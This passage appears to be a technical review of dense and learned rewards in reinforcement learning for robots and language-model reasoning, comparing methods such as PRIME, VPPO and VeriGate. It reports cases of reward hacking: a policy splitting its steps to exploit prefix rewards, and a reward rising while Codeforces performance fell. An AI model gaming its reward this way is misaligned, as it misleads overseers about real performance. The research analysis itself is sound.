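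By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) rewards failed attempts for how closely they resemble successful ones in the same training batch. This gives partial credit, but each attempt gets a single reward rather than one for each step, to avoid the risk that detailed handmade rewards can lead a policy to settle for a poor solution.

### From ten scores to a reward at every step

The reward formula requires a score at every step, but the verifier scores only ten frames. Kwok and colleagues do not explain how they handle the other steps. They could have held each score until the next scored frame, interpolated linearly between neighbouring scores, or added a reward only at the ten scored frames.

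These choices lead to very different totals. Suppose ten scores rise evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 over an attempt of 200 steps. Adding each score once gives 5.5, while holding each score for 20 steps gives 110. Anyone repeating the experiment with λ = 1 could therefore make the progress reward 20 times too large or too small relative to the success reward.

The difference may have been smaller in practice because π0 carries out several movements per noise choice, and DSRL treats each group of movements as a single step. With 20 movements per choice, an attempt of 200 movements produces ten records, which the ten frames could match one to one. An attempt of 400 movements would produce 20 records, so half of them would have no matching frame and would still need a score.

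Widely spaced frames also miss short events. If the robot drops the bottle and picks it up again between two frames, the scores show steady progress and the robot earns the same reward as if it had never dropped it. Scoring more frames would catch more of these mistakes but take more compute per attempt.

### Results from other robot reward models

Several teams have trained robots with the reward models whose scores were compared earlier. Only some of these experiments compared a progress reward with a sparse one in off-policy training, as the ketchup test did.

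The closest comparison is in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which trained simulated robots from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks with five seeds, using a version of its reward model trained only on other LIBERO tasks. It also used the full model on real robots, for DSRL and learning from a fixed dataset. Lee and colleagues ran DSRL on a real arm with RoboReward, which gives one graded score at the end of each attempt, so their reward was no denser in time than a success reward. Wu and colleagues used the on-policy method PPO (proximal policy optimization) in simulation, so they had no replay buffer to rewrite. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a learned reward to label a small set of demonstrations, pre-trained a policy on them, and then fine-tuned the policy on new tasks with the same reward.

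| Experiment | Robot | Training method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, ketchup | Simulated | DSRL with SAC | Sparse reward | Factor of 1.8; final success 76% against 69% |
| Liang and colleagues, two LIBERO-90 tasks | Simulated | Online, from scratch | Sparse reward | Factor of 2 to 4 |
| Liang and colleagues, bowl onto table | Real | DSRL on π0 | RoboReward-4B | 85% against 55%, from 20% |
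| Liang and colleagues, corn into pot, then lid | Real | DSRL on π0 | RoboReward-4B | 70% against 20%, from 20% |
| Liang and colleagues, bread into oven and bowl onto plate | Real | Implicit Q-learning on fixed data | Sparse reward and RoboReward-4B | 2.4 times the success rate of the better baseline, on average |
| Lee and colleagues, toy monkey onto towel | Real | DSRL on a diffusion policy | Human success reward | 50% against 75%, from 5% |
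| Lee and colleagues, open drawer | Real | DSRL on a diffusion policy | Human success reward | 80% against 90%, from 10% |
| Wu and colleagues, ManiSkill3 tasks | Simulated | PPO, on-policy | Simulator's own reward | 58.9% against 60.7%, from 55.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, new task variations | Simulated and real | Pre-training on fixed data, then online | Other methods (simulated); pretrained policy (real) | 2 times better (simulated); 5 times better (real) |

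The LIBERO-90 result supports the ketchup result and shows a larger speedup. The robots started from scratch, so they had more to learn before sparse rewards became frequent, which may explain part of the difference. Liang and colleagues chose these two tasks because training with a sparse reward eventually reaches almost 100% success on them. This allows a clean comparison of learning speed but leaves out tasks on which a sparse reward fails altogether.

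In their real-robot DSRL runs, both conditions used a learned reward, and the reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded and should end. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's lead therefore shows how much verifier quality matters when the critic learns from the verifier's output with no exact check, but it does not measure how much faster training is with dense rewards than with sparse ones. Training was short, at 10,000 steps and no more than 45 minutes for the bowl task.

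In the experiment with fixed data, step rewards also let the learner rely less on distant rewards. The team tried discount factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for each reward, and Robometer worked best at 0.90. With that factor, a success reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.005 of its value, compared with 0.61 at a factor of 0.99. A learner with a sparse reward therefore needs the higher factor to learn from a distant success, but its value estimates then have to cover a long and uncertain future. RoboReward did about as well as the sparse reward, which the team attributes to RoboReward's coarse scores and its high scores for poor attempts.

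The results of Lee and colleagues are less favourable to learned rewards. After 6,000 training steps, the policy trained on a person's judgements of success or failure was better on both tasks. Each policy had only 20 test trials, so the gap on the monkey task, 10 successes against 15, could be chance. But their simulations gave a similar result. On three tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, DSRL did nearly as well with learned progress scores as with the simulator's true success signal. It did much worse with a model trained to predict only success or failure.

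So when the success signal is exact, a single graded score per attempt may add nothing. In these experiments, replacing the exact signal with a learned one did less harm with graded scores than with yes-or-no verdicts, perhaps because a wrong verdict changes the reward by its full amount, while a wrong grade usually changes it by only part of that. This is a good reason to use graded scores on a real robot with no automatic check for success, but it isn't evidence that they speed up learning where such a check exists.

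In the PPO experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the policy for about 768,000 steps using only the model's scores, with no success reward. The 3.3-point gain is about two-thirds of the gain from the simulator's own reward, though each condition had a single training run. Using the sum of three learned rewards (for progress, completion and which of two frames is closer to the goal) gave 55.3%, slightly below the starting policy. Training with the untrained base model's progress scores also made the policy slightly worse, at 54.4%.

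The real-robot tests did not use reinforcement learning. The verifier scored 60 stored attempts per task, and the policy then learned to imitate the good ones and the useful beginnings of others. Success rates rose on all four tasks, including from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer and from 8.3% to 88.3% for pulling out a tissue. When the untrained base model picked the attempts, the success rate reached 95.0% on the tissue task but fell to 18.3% on the drawer task. Choosing which stored attempts to copy is a simpler use of a verifier than rewriting rewards, but poor scores can do harm in both cases.

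### Rewards that go stale

Kwok and colleagues used the same verifier throughout training. Many developers will want to change theirs, for example by retraining it on the policy's latest attempts or correcting the prompt. When they do, the rewards already stored stay the same. On-policy training soon discards old attempts, but a replay buffer may keep them until training ends.

Suppose the first verifier gives a score of 0.8 to a robot that hovers over the target, and an improved verifier gives 0.3. If 80% of the hovering records in the buffer were scored by the first verifier, their average score is still 0.70. The critic learns from that average, so the robot keeps hovering after the developers think they have fixed the problem. If the verifier is replaced at step 500,000 and the buffer discards nothing, half of all records still have scores from the first verifier at step 1,000,000, and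 a third still do at step 1,500,000.

The thorough remedy is to keep the frames and rescore them. A run of 1.5 million steps with 300 steps per attempt contains 5,000 attempts. If 60% succeed and the program rewrites rewards only for successful attempts, rescoring ten frames per attempt with three evaluations per frame takes 90,000 evaluations. That is practical once, but not after every small update. Discarding the old records takes less computation, but loses the experience that off-policy learning is meant to reuse. Either way, the critic needs further training because its estimates still reflect the old rewards.

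It helps to store the environment reward, the progress score and the verifier's version in separate fields, and to add the reward and score only when the learner draws a record. A developer can then change λ without calling the verifier, and rescore only the records that need it. Freezing the verifier removes the need to rescore records, as long as its scores stay accurate.

Adding progress rewards only to successful attempts causes a slower kind of staleness, even when the verifier never changes, because whether a good grasp earns a reward depends on what the robot did afterwards. Suppose the buffer holds 100 early attempts in which the robot grasped the bottle well but placed it successfully only 20% of the time, and 100 recent ones in which it succeeded 70% of the time. The grasp then earned a progress reward in 45% of the records, although it now leads to success about 70% of the time.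 The average progress reward for the grasp reflects the skill of all the policies that filled the buffer, and it lags behind the current policy's skill for as long as the earlier policies' failures remain there.

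## On-policy training: scoring the reasoning of language models

Reinforcement learning for language models is mostly on-policy, so it doesn't reuse outdated scores from a replay buffer, but the verifier has to score new answers for every update.

Papers use "dense" to describe two ways of turning the scores into rewards. Some give each finished answer one graded score, usually on top of the exact checker's 0 or 1. Others use the scores to reward each step or token.

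### How each kind of score enters the advantage

Giving each answer a graded score requires no change to GRPO. The score becomes part of the answer's reward, and every token in the answer still gets the same advantage.

For step scores, GRPO has a process-supervised form that accumulates them, as *TreeHCA* (2026) describes. It normalizes all the step scores in the group, then adds them up from each step to the end of the answer:

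advantage of step j = Σ_{k ≥ j} (score of step k − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a group contains two wrong answers to the cookie problem, each three lines long. Answer A goes wrong in its third line and answer B in its second. A process reward model (PRM) gives 0.9 to each line before the mistake and 0.1 to each line from the mistake onwards. The graded score is the average over the lines, which is 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B.

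| Line | Step score | Advantage, one score per answer | Advantage, step scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, correct | 0.9 | +1 | +1 |
| A2, correct | 0.9 | +1 | 0 |
| A3, the mistake | 0.1 | +1 | −1 |
| B1, correct | 0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| B2, the mistake | 0.1 | −1 | −2 |
| B3, built on the mistake | 0.1 | −1 | −1 |

With one score per answer, A's false last line earns as much as its correct lines. Adding up step scores penalizes the mistakes, but it also penalizes B's correct first line for what came after it. (Process advantage verifiers avoid this by crediting each step only with its own reward.)

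### The MATH experiment

Kwok and colleagues gave each answer one graded score. They trained Qwen3-8B on MATH with 16 answers per group, 64 groups per update and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. An answer's reward was the sum of a correctness reward, a format reward and 0.1 times a score for its reasoning.

The reasoning score came from pairwise comparisons by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The verifier scores both answers in a pair between 0 and 1, and a formula turns the difference into a preference:

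preference for i over j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

Because R stays between 0 and 1, even the most one-sided comparison gives a preference of only 0.73. To save computation, the program first compares each answer with two others, then compares the top few with the whole group. It averages each answer's preferences and rescales the averages within the group to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

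Over three seeds, training with the reasoning score took about 10% fewer updates to reach the same accuracy, a sample-efficiency factor of about 1.1. The same paper's factor for the ketchup task was 1.8. The 10% reduction does not account for the verifier's computation. If five leading answers are each compared with the whole group, ranking 16 answers takes about 72 comparisons, so scoring 1,024 answers takes roughly 4,600 comparisons per update.

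### A group in which every answer is wrong

Kwok and colleagues added the score mainly for groups in which every answer is wrong. We can see what the score does by adding two more wrong answers to the cookie example. Answer C comes from reading the question as one dozen cookies per batch, and answer D comes from dividing 16 by 4. The preferences below are invented, and all four answers get the same format reward.

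| Wrong answer | Average preference | Added reward | Advantage without the score | Advantage with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | +0.137 | 0 | +1.37 |
| B | 0.51 | +0.034 | 0 | +0.34 |
| C | 0.49 | −0.034 | 0 | −0.34 |
| D | 0.46 | −0.137 | 0 | −1.37 |

This group now gives the policy a training signal, which shifts it towards the answer that came closest. But the policy also becomes more likely to write "96 / 16 = 5", because that line shares A's advantage of +1.37. B gets a positive advantage too, although it is wrong from its second line on.

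The weight of 0.1 does not reduce the score's effect on the advantages in this group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which here comes entirely from the score, so the 0.1 cancels. With some GRPO variants, which subtract the mean without dividing, the advantages would stay at the much smaller values in the "Added reward" column.

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the weight works as intended. The highest and lowest of 16 standardized scores can differ by at most about 5.7, so the score can change the gap between two rewards by at most 0.57. If a right answer earns 1 for correctness and a wrong one 0, the right one always gets the higher reward, provided their format rewards are equal. The score also ranks answers when every answer in a group is right. This could discourage flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number, but it could also teach the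 policy whatever style the verifier scores highly.

The small gain would make sense if Qwen3-8B rarely failed all 16 attempts at a problem, but Kwok and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Their token limit may have caused some of these complete failures by cutting answers off before they reached a result.

### PRIME: a reward for every token

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that rewards every token without step labels. PRIME relies on a finding from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that a model trained only to tell right answers from wrong ones can also score individual tokens if its score has a particular form.

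PRIME starts with two copies of the policy. One copy, π_φ, is the verifier and keeps learning, while the other, π_ref, stays frozen. The reward for a token y_t is

r(y_t) = β · log [π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text)]

with β = 0.05. If the verifier gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the verifier gives it only 0.1, the reward is about −0.055. At the start of training the two copies agree, so every reward is 0.

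To train the verifier, the program adds up an answer's token rewards and converts the total into a predicted chance that the answer is right. It then adjusts the verifier to bring this prediction closer to the exact checker's 0 or 1. Tokens typical of right answers become more probable under the verifier than under the frozen copy, so they earn a positive reward.

For each update, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and the exact checker marks them. The program drops problems that were too easy or too hard and computes the token rewards for the rest. It then updates the verifier on the same answers before updating the policy. Retraining the verifier requires no new labels because policy training already needs the checker's results.

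When Cui and colleagues froze a verifier, it became steadily worse at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, while verifiers they kept training improved. The policy learned less with a verifier trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples than with a fresh copy. The team attributes this to the extra data coming from other models, whereas a fresh copy learns only from the policy's own answers.

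The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and compared PRIME with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. PRIME reached RLOO's final training reward in 40% of the steps, a factor of 2.5, and its own final training reward was 6.9% higher. The team also added PRIME to other algorithms and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 steps:

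| Algorithm | Exact checker only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |

PRIME helped in all four cases, but the gain for GRPO was less than half the gain for RLOO.

### How much of PRIME's gain comes from the tokens

PRIME's token rewards do less credit assignment than one might expect. Let v_t be the sum of the rewards before token t, and r_φ(y) the total for the whole answer. Without discounting, the rewards from token t to the end add up to

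r_φ(y) − v_t

The term v_t depends only on earlier text, so it is a baseline and drops out of the average update, as it does with prover-based rewards. On average, the token rewards therefore act like one graded score for the whole answer, r_φ(y), though subtracting v_t may reduce the noise in individual updates. (The full method also subtracts an average from each token reward, which adds a term that depends on the answer's length.)

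One of the team's comparisons fits this reading. Using the verifier only as a baseline gives the advantage R − v_t, where R is the exact checker's result. Using the token rewards gives R + r_φ(y) − v_t, which differs only by the whole-answer score, r_φ(y). Average accuracy was 36.0% with R alone, 36.6% with the baseline, and 37.8% with the token rewards. Cui and colleagues conclude that process reward models work better as rewards than as value estimates, but the comparison doesn't show that the policy benefited from knowing which tokens were good.

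*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a possible weakness in PRIME's token scores. Training fits only the total score for a finished answer, but PRIME then uses the scores of unfinished ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) adds that such token rewards often generalize poorly and are noisy.

PRIME also does not help with problems that the policy never solves, because its difficulty filter removes them. When Cui and colleagues started from a base model without the usual fine-tuning, progress levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the answers had become too similar.

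### Rewarding a wrong answer up to its first mistake

Two methods from 2026 use step scores but let the exact checker's result override them. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a process reward model (PRM) only to find the first mistake in a wrong answer. They argue that it is hard to decide whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7, but that the first mistake has a definite position, so benchmarks can test whether a PRM finds it.

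Wrong answers often begin with correct steps. In 3,000 wrong answers from training, 88% had at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. The team also sampled 32 answers to each of 30 competition problems from AIME 2025. On eight problems where all 32 answers were wrong, continuing from the correct opening of a wrong answer led to at least one right answer. The correct openings may not explain this, because the team sampled 32 continuations from each opening, which is up to 1,024 further attempts per problem, and some of that many attempts from scratch might also have succeeded.

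Their algorithm, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), works as follows:

1. The policy numbers its steps, and the exact checker marks the final answer.
2. If the answer is right, every token gets a value of 1, whatever the PRM's scores.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program looks for the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8. Tokens before that step get 0.5, and the rest get 0.
4. The program averages the values within each answer, then averages these results over the group. It subtracts the group average from every token's value, without dividing by the standard deviation.

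If all lines are the same length, the averages for answers A and B in the first table are 0.33 and 0.17, so the group average is 0.25. The three correct lines each get +0.25, and the other three each get −0.25. Unlike the two earlier methods, VPPO gives every line the right sign, including B's correct first line.

This works only if the PRM finds the right step, and even then the policy can exploit it. In early runs, the policy learned to split its work into many small steps. If a long step contains an error near its end, splitting it moves most of its text into new, correct steps that earn a reward. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, choosing a part as long as the question itself. (In the cookie example this rule would remove the whole reward, because the question is longer than the correct lines. Competition solutions are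 much longer.)

The researchers compared VPPO with plain GRPO and with two ways of giving one graded score per answer. One mixes the average PRM score with the correctness reward. The other gives wrong answers partial credit based on their share of correct steps. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Average PRM score | Share of correct steps | VPPO |
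|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and each training step took about 1.1 times as long. The graded scores did worse than plain GRPO in five of six comparisons, so the small gain Kwok and colleagues found on MATH may not hold for other graded scores.

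VPPO also helped when the models had many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and 2025, the 8B model solved 59.9% of the problems after VPPO and 53.3% after GRPO. This suggests that rewarding good openings preserved some alternative approaches that GRPO would have discouraged.

Liu and colleagues also prove that in a simplified tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the tree's depth under a success reward, but only about linearly under their reward. The measured gains are much smaller, as expected when the PRM is imperfect and the policy can often already solve the problems.

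### Using step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the PRM further. It uses the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong, and otherwise runs ordinary GRPO. Such groups are common. With eight answers per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

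For such a group, VeriGate adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the answer, then subtracts the mean of these sums and divides by their standard deviation. The sums are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1 for answer A, and 1.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for answer B. The advantages are +1.75, +0.40 and −0.95 for A, and +0.55, −0.80 and −0.95 for B. The signs are right again, but partly because earlier steps have more scores to add up. If every answer in a group had five steps and every step scored 0.8, the first step would get an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41, although their PRM scores were equal.

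Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if the policy raises all of these sums by the same amount. This offers limited protection, because a writing style that raises the score of every step by 0.1 raises the first sum by 1.0 in a ten-step answer but by only 0.3 in a three-step one, which changes the advantages.

The paper reports average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for a 7B model. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks, which gives the lowest-scoring benchmarks a lot of weight. For the 7B model, over two-thirds of the 12% comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem solved out of 30. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the 1.5B model and 1.6 for the 7B model.

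Averaging the six benchmarks for the 1.5B model also shows which parts of the method matter:

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact checker only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Exact checker only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| One PRM score per answer, no exact checker | 10.0% |
| One PRM score per answer, only if every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| Step scores, no exact checker | 21.7% |
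| Step scores, only if every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Letting the exact checker decide whenever it can adds 16.7 points with one score per answer and 6.1 points with step scores. With that rule, step scores add only 1.1 points over a single score. So for this model, the choice of when to use the PRM mattered much more than the choice between scoring whole answers and scoring steps. VeriGate leads Dr. GRPO by 1.2 points, which is small for benchmarks of this size.

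A further test used only hard problems and scored the trained policies' answers with a second PRM as well as the one used in training. The policy trained on one PRM score per answer, without the exact checker, averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 on the training PRM and 0.14 on the second, so it had adapted less to the training PRM's quirks. But the exact checker accepted only about 1.6% of its answers, compared with 1.7% of the other policy's, so VeriGate's higher score on the second PRM did not come with more correct answers.

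### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

DeepSeek's team tried process reward models early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the project's history, lists the reasons from DeepSeek's report. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model complicates the pipeline.

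The team then trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. Its accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so a success reward can be enough when a strong starting model gets a lot of training. The same paper shows reward hacking in a model trained on a learned helpfulness score. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The score was given to whole responses, so reward hacking isn't specific to rewarding steps.

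Later work addresses some of these objections. PRIME scores tokens, so it doesn't need to define steps, and it retrains its verifier on results that training already produces. VPPO still needs defined steps, and its policy exploited the definition by splitting steps.

Judging whether a step is correct remains difficult. Agrawal and colleagues found that a PRM's scores matched the exact checker reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, where it gave many right answers low scores. A policy is also most likely to fail every attempt on hard problems, so VeriGate relies most on the PRM for the problems where its scores are least accurate.

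"Inevitably" looks too strong, since PRIME, VPPO and VeriGate all improved test accuracy. But adding an exact checker does not always prevent reward hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) added PRM scores to exact results with equal weight, using code from PURE, another method for training on step scores. For runs where reward hacking set in, the published accuracies come from the last checkpoint saved before it began. One run failed before saving a checkpoint.

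The newer experiments are also much shorter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, compared with 592 for PRIME's longest main run and at most 900 for VeriGate. Most of the newer models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests are in mathematics. A policy that finds no exploit in 900 steps might find one in 8,000, so these results do not refute DeepSeek's objection to learned process rewards in large-scale training.

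### Agents that act over many turns

Kwok and colleagues tested only single-turn answers and left longer tasks to future work. Defining a step, one of DeepSeek's problems, is easier in tasks where an agent searches, runs commands or uses a website, because each turn is a natural step.

Some methods get turn rewards without a learned verifier. GiGPO finds attempts that reach the same state, such as the same web page, and compares the results of the different actions they took there. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) notes that GiGPO and its successors all derive their step signal from the group's outcomes. If attempts are rewarded for success, this signal disappears when they all fail. The paper's method uses a general-purpose model, without further training, to judge each step and adds the result to the advantage. This is close to the extension that Kwok and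 colleagues propose.

Rewards for search agents can also come from the known answer to a training question. IGPO, as *TreeHCA* describes it, rewards a turn for making that answer more likely. If a search raises the answer's average probability per token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 0.5 − log 0.2, about 0.92. IGPO normalizes these rewards separately from the reward for the final answer. It can reward a useful search in a failed attempt, but only on tasks with a known answer.

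*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends PRIME's approach to agents. It applies the log-ratio reward to whole actions and trains the verifier to identify which of two attempts did better. This comparison can also use partial success, whereas PRIME requires a yes-or-no result, which many agent tasks don't have.

*RSPO* (2026) warns that step rewards can speed up agent training but may conflict with the reward for the final result. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) avoids this conflict by keeping step scores out of the reward and using them only to choose where to sample more attempts. If a judge rates an agent's position after turn 5 as promising, the program starts extra attempts from there and rewards only the final result. A mistaken judge can still waste computation and skew which situations the agent practises,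 but it cannot cause a failed attempt to be rewarded.

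## What the reported savings in training mean

The sample-efficiency factors reported so far range from about 1.1 to 6. The factor is the number of training steps the baseline needs to reach a chosen level of success, divided by the number the new method needs. It depends heavily on the chosen level, and it doesn't account for how much compute each step takes.

### Reading the factor off two curves

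To find the factor, draw a horizontal line across both learning curves at the chosen level and note the step at which each curve crosses it. The numbers here are invented:

| Success level | Baseline | With progress rewards | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 steps | 80 steps | 1.25 |
| 40% | 300 steps | 150 steps | 2 |
| 60% | 900 steps | 300 steps | 3 |
| 70% | never | 600 steps | none |

A team with these curves could truthfully report 1.25, 2 or 3. Kwok and colleagues give their ketchup factor for a range of levels, which is more informative than giving it for one, but the range stops at 0.6, so it omits the last part of the baseline's curve.

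The choice of level matters most where a curve is nearly flat. PRIME's factor of 2.5 comes from the training reward, but Cui and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven test benchmarks. The baseline had 36.9% at step 240. PRIME had 36.8% at step 80, 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240. At a level of 36.8%, the factor is about 3. Raising the level to 36.9% lowers the factor to 1.4, because PRIME reaches that accuracy at about step 167 if accuracy rises evenly between measurements. The baseline may also have come close to its final accuracy well before step 240, which would lower both factors.

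### Seeds, checkpoints and weak baselines

Two runs of the same method differ by chance because each random seed leads to different sampled attempts. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that changes the credit for right answers. With the seed used in the main experiment, the variant's single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems was 1.0 percentage point higher than GRPO's, but with two other seeds it was 0.1 and 0.5 points lower. These experiments didn't use a learned verifier, but experiments that do have the same kind of noise.

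Detecting a small gain takes many seeds. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a gain of 0.7 points over 24 pairs of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 1.2. With three pairs and the same spread, the interval would extend about 2.9 points on either side of the estimate. Kwok and colleagues used three seeds on MATH, which is few for measuring a saving of 10%.

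If a team saves ten checkpoints of a model during training and reports the one with the highest test score, the result is biased upward because the choice partly selects for luck. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports best checkpoints for its method, PURE. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, combining step scores with some exact answer checks averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for exact checks alone. Most of this lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 46.0% and 45.3%.

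Measuring the savings factor when a training curve first reaches a given level introduces a similar bias, because a noisy curve can reach that level by luck and then fall below it again. Averaging over seeds, or requiring the curve to stay above the level, reduces the problem.

A slow baseline also inflates the reported savings. When Singh and colleagues doubled GRPO's learning rate on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose by 1.9 points with no change to the reward. PRIME's baseline averaged 42.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after 240 steps, and PRIME's final model averaged 48.9% after 592. Cheng and colleagues list 48.0% for SimpleRL-Zoo, another team's model that started from the same base model but trained on success rewards alone. The training data, the amount of training and one of the test sets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a better success-only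 recipe might have closed much of the gap between PRIME and its baseline.

### The main claims side by side

| Claim | Factor | Unit counted | Baseline's reward | Policy | Task | Source of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues, MATH | 1.1 | Optimizer steps | Exact answer check and format reward | Qwen3-8B | MATH | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
| Kwok and colleagues, ketchup | 1.8 | Environment steps | Simulator's sparse reward | π0, steered through its noise | LIBERO | Qwen 3.6 35B, prompted |
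| Cui and colleagues, PRIME | 2.5 | Training steps, read on training reward | Exact check | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics and code | Copy of the policy, trained on exact results |
| Cheng and colleagues, PURE | About 3 | Training steps, read on MATH-500 accuracy | Exact answer check | Qwen2.5-Math models | MATH, levels 3–5 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on human step labels |
| Setlur and colleagues | 5 and 6 | Training iterations | Outcome reward, exact or learned | Gemma 9B and 2B | MATH | Gemma 9B, trained on sampled completions |

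These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because a step saved in one experiment is not equivalent to a step saved in another. An environment step is a movement of a robot arm, so saving one saves robot time. An optimizer step is an update to the policy's weights. Kwok and colleagues used 1,024 newly generated answers for each update in their MATH experiment, whereas Setlur and colleagues used batches of 32. Within a single comparison, the size of a step doesn't affect the relative saving if it is the same in both runs.

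The savings factor also depends on the baseline. Setlur and colleagues call theirs reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model (ORM), but their formula for it uses an exact match with the known answer. If the runs used a learned ORM, part of the factor could come from the ORM's mistakes, and a model trained with an exact check might have learned faster. The other baselines in the table all used exact rewards.

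### How much scoring can cost

Suppose the baseline needs N attempts and each costs c, including generating the attempt and updating the policy. A method with factor g needs N/g attempts, but each also costs s to score. If both methods use the same number of attempts per step, the new method costs less overall only if

(N/g) · (c + s) < N · c, or s < (g − 1) · c

With a factor of 1.8, scoring an attempt must therefore take less than 80% of the computation used for everything else in that attempt. With a factor of 1.1, the limit is 10%, and with a factor of 6, it is five times as much as everything else. The 2B run of Setlur and colleagues needed about 2.4 times less computation than its baseline, which implies that scoring took about 1.5 times as much computation as the rest. That is well within the limit, but it reduces the saving from a factor of 6 to about 2.4.

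Suppose each attempt on a real robot takes 60 seconds, including resetting the scene. If scoring reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor of 1.8, it saves money when it costs less than 48 seconds of robot time per attempt. The ketchup experiment's settings require 30 evaluations per scored attempt, so each evaluation must cost less than 1.6 seconds of robot time. Wu and colleagues' robot reward model took about 0.36 seconds per query, or about 11 seconds for 30 evaluations. If a second of computing costs as much as a second of robot time, the total cost falls by about 34%. Computing probably costs much less, since a real robot often needs a person nearby. The verifier can also score one attempt while the robot makes the next.

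However, Kwok and colleagues measured the factor of 1.8 in simulation, where attempts can take little computing. If a simulated attempt and its share of the updates took 5 seconds of computing, scoring would have to take less than 4 seconds per attempt to save computing time overall. If scoring took 11 seconds, the total would be about 78% higher than without scoring. Scoring only successful attempts, as they did by default, would reduce that increase.

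On MATH, the 10% limit looks very hard to meet. Ranking 16 answers takes about 72 comparisons with five leading answers and 29 with one. The judge reads two answers per comparison, so it reads between 3.6 and 9 answers for every one the policy writes. Its prompt also includes an instruction to analyze both answers before scoring them. For each answer the policy writes, this judging would have to cost less than a tenth of what it costs to write the answer, which is at most 512 tokens, and train on it. On-policy training also has to wait for the scores before updating the policy, so a slow judge can cancel the saving in time as well as in money.

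PRIME is closer to the limit. It trains a verifier as large as the policy and also runs a frozen copy, which may roughly double the arithmetic per step. If it does, total arithmetic would still fall by about 20% with a factor of 2.5, but would rise by about 40% with the factor of 1.4 from the test benchmarks.

### Adding the cost of the verifier

A prompted model needs no training, but a trained verifier has a one-off cost, V. The saving then has to cover that too:

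V < N · c − (N/g) · (c + s)

If several runs use the same verifier, V can be as large as their combined savings.

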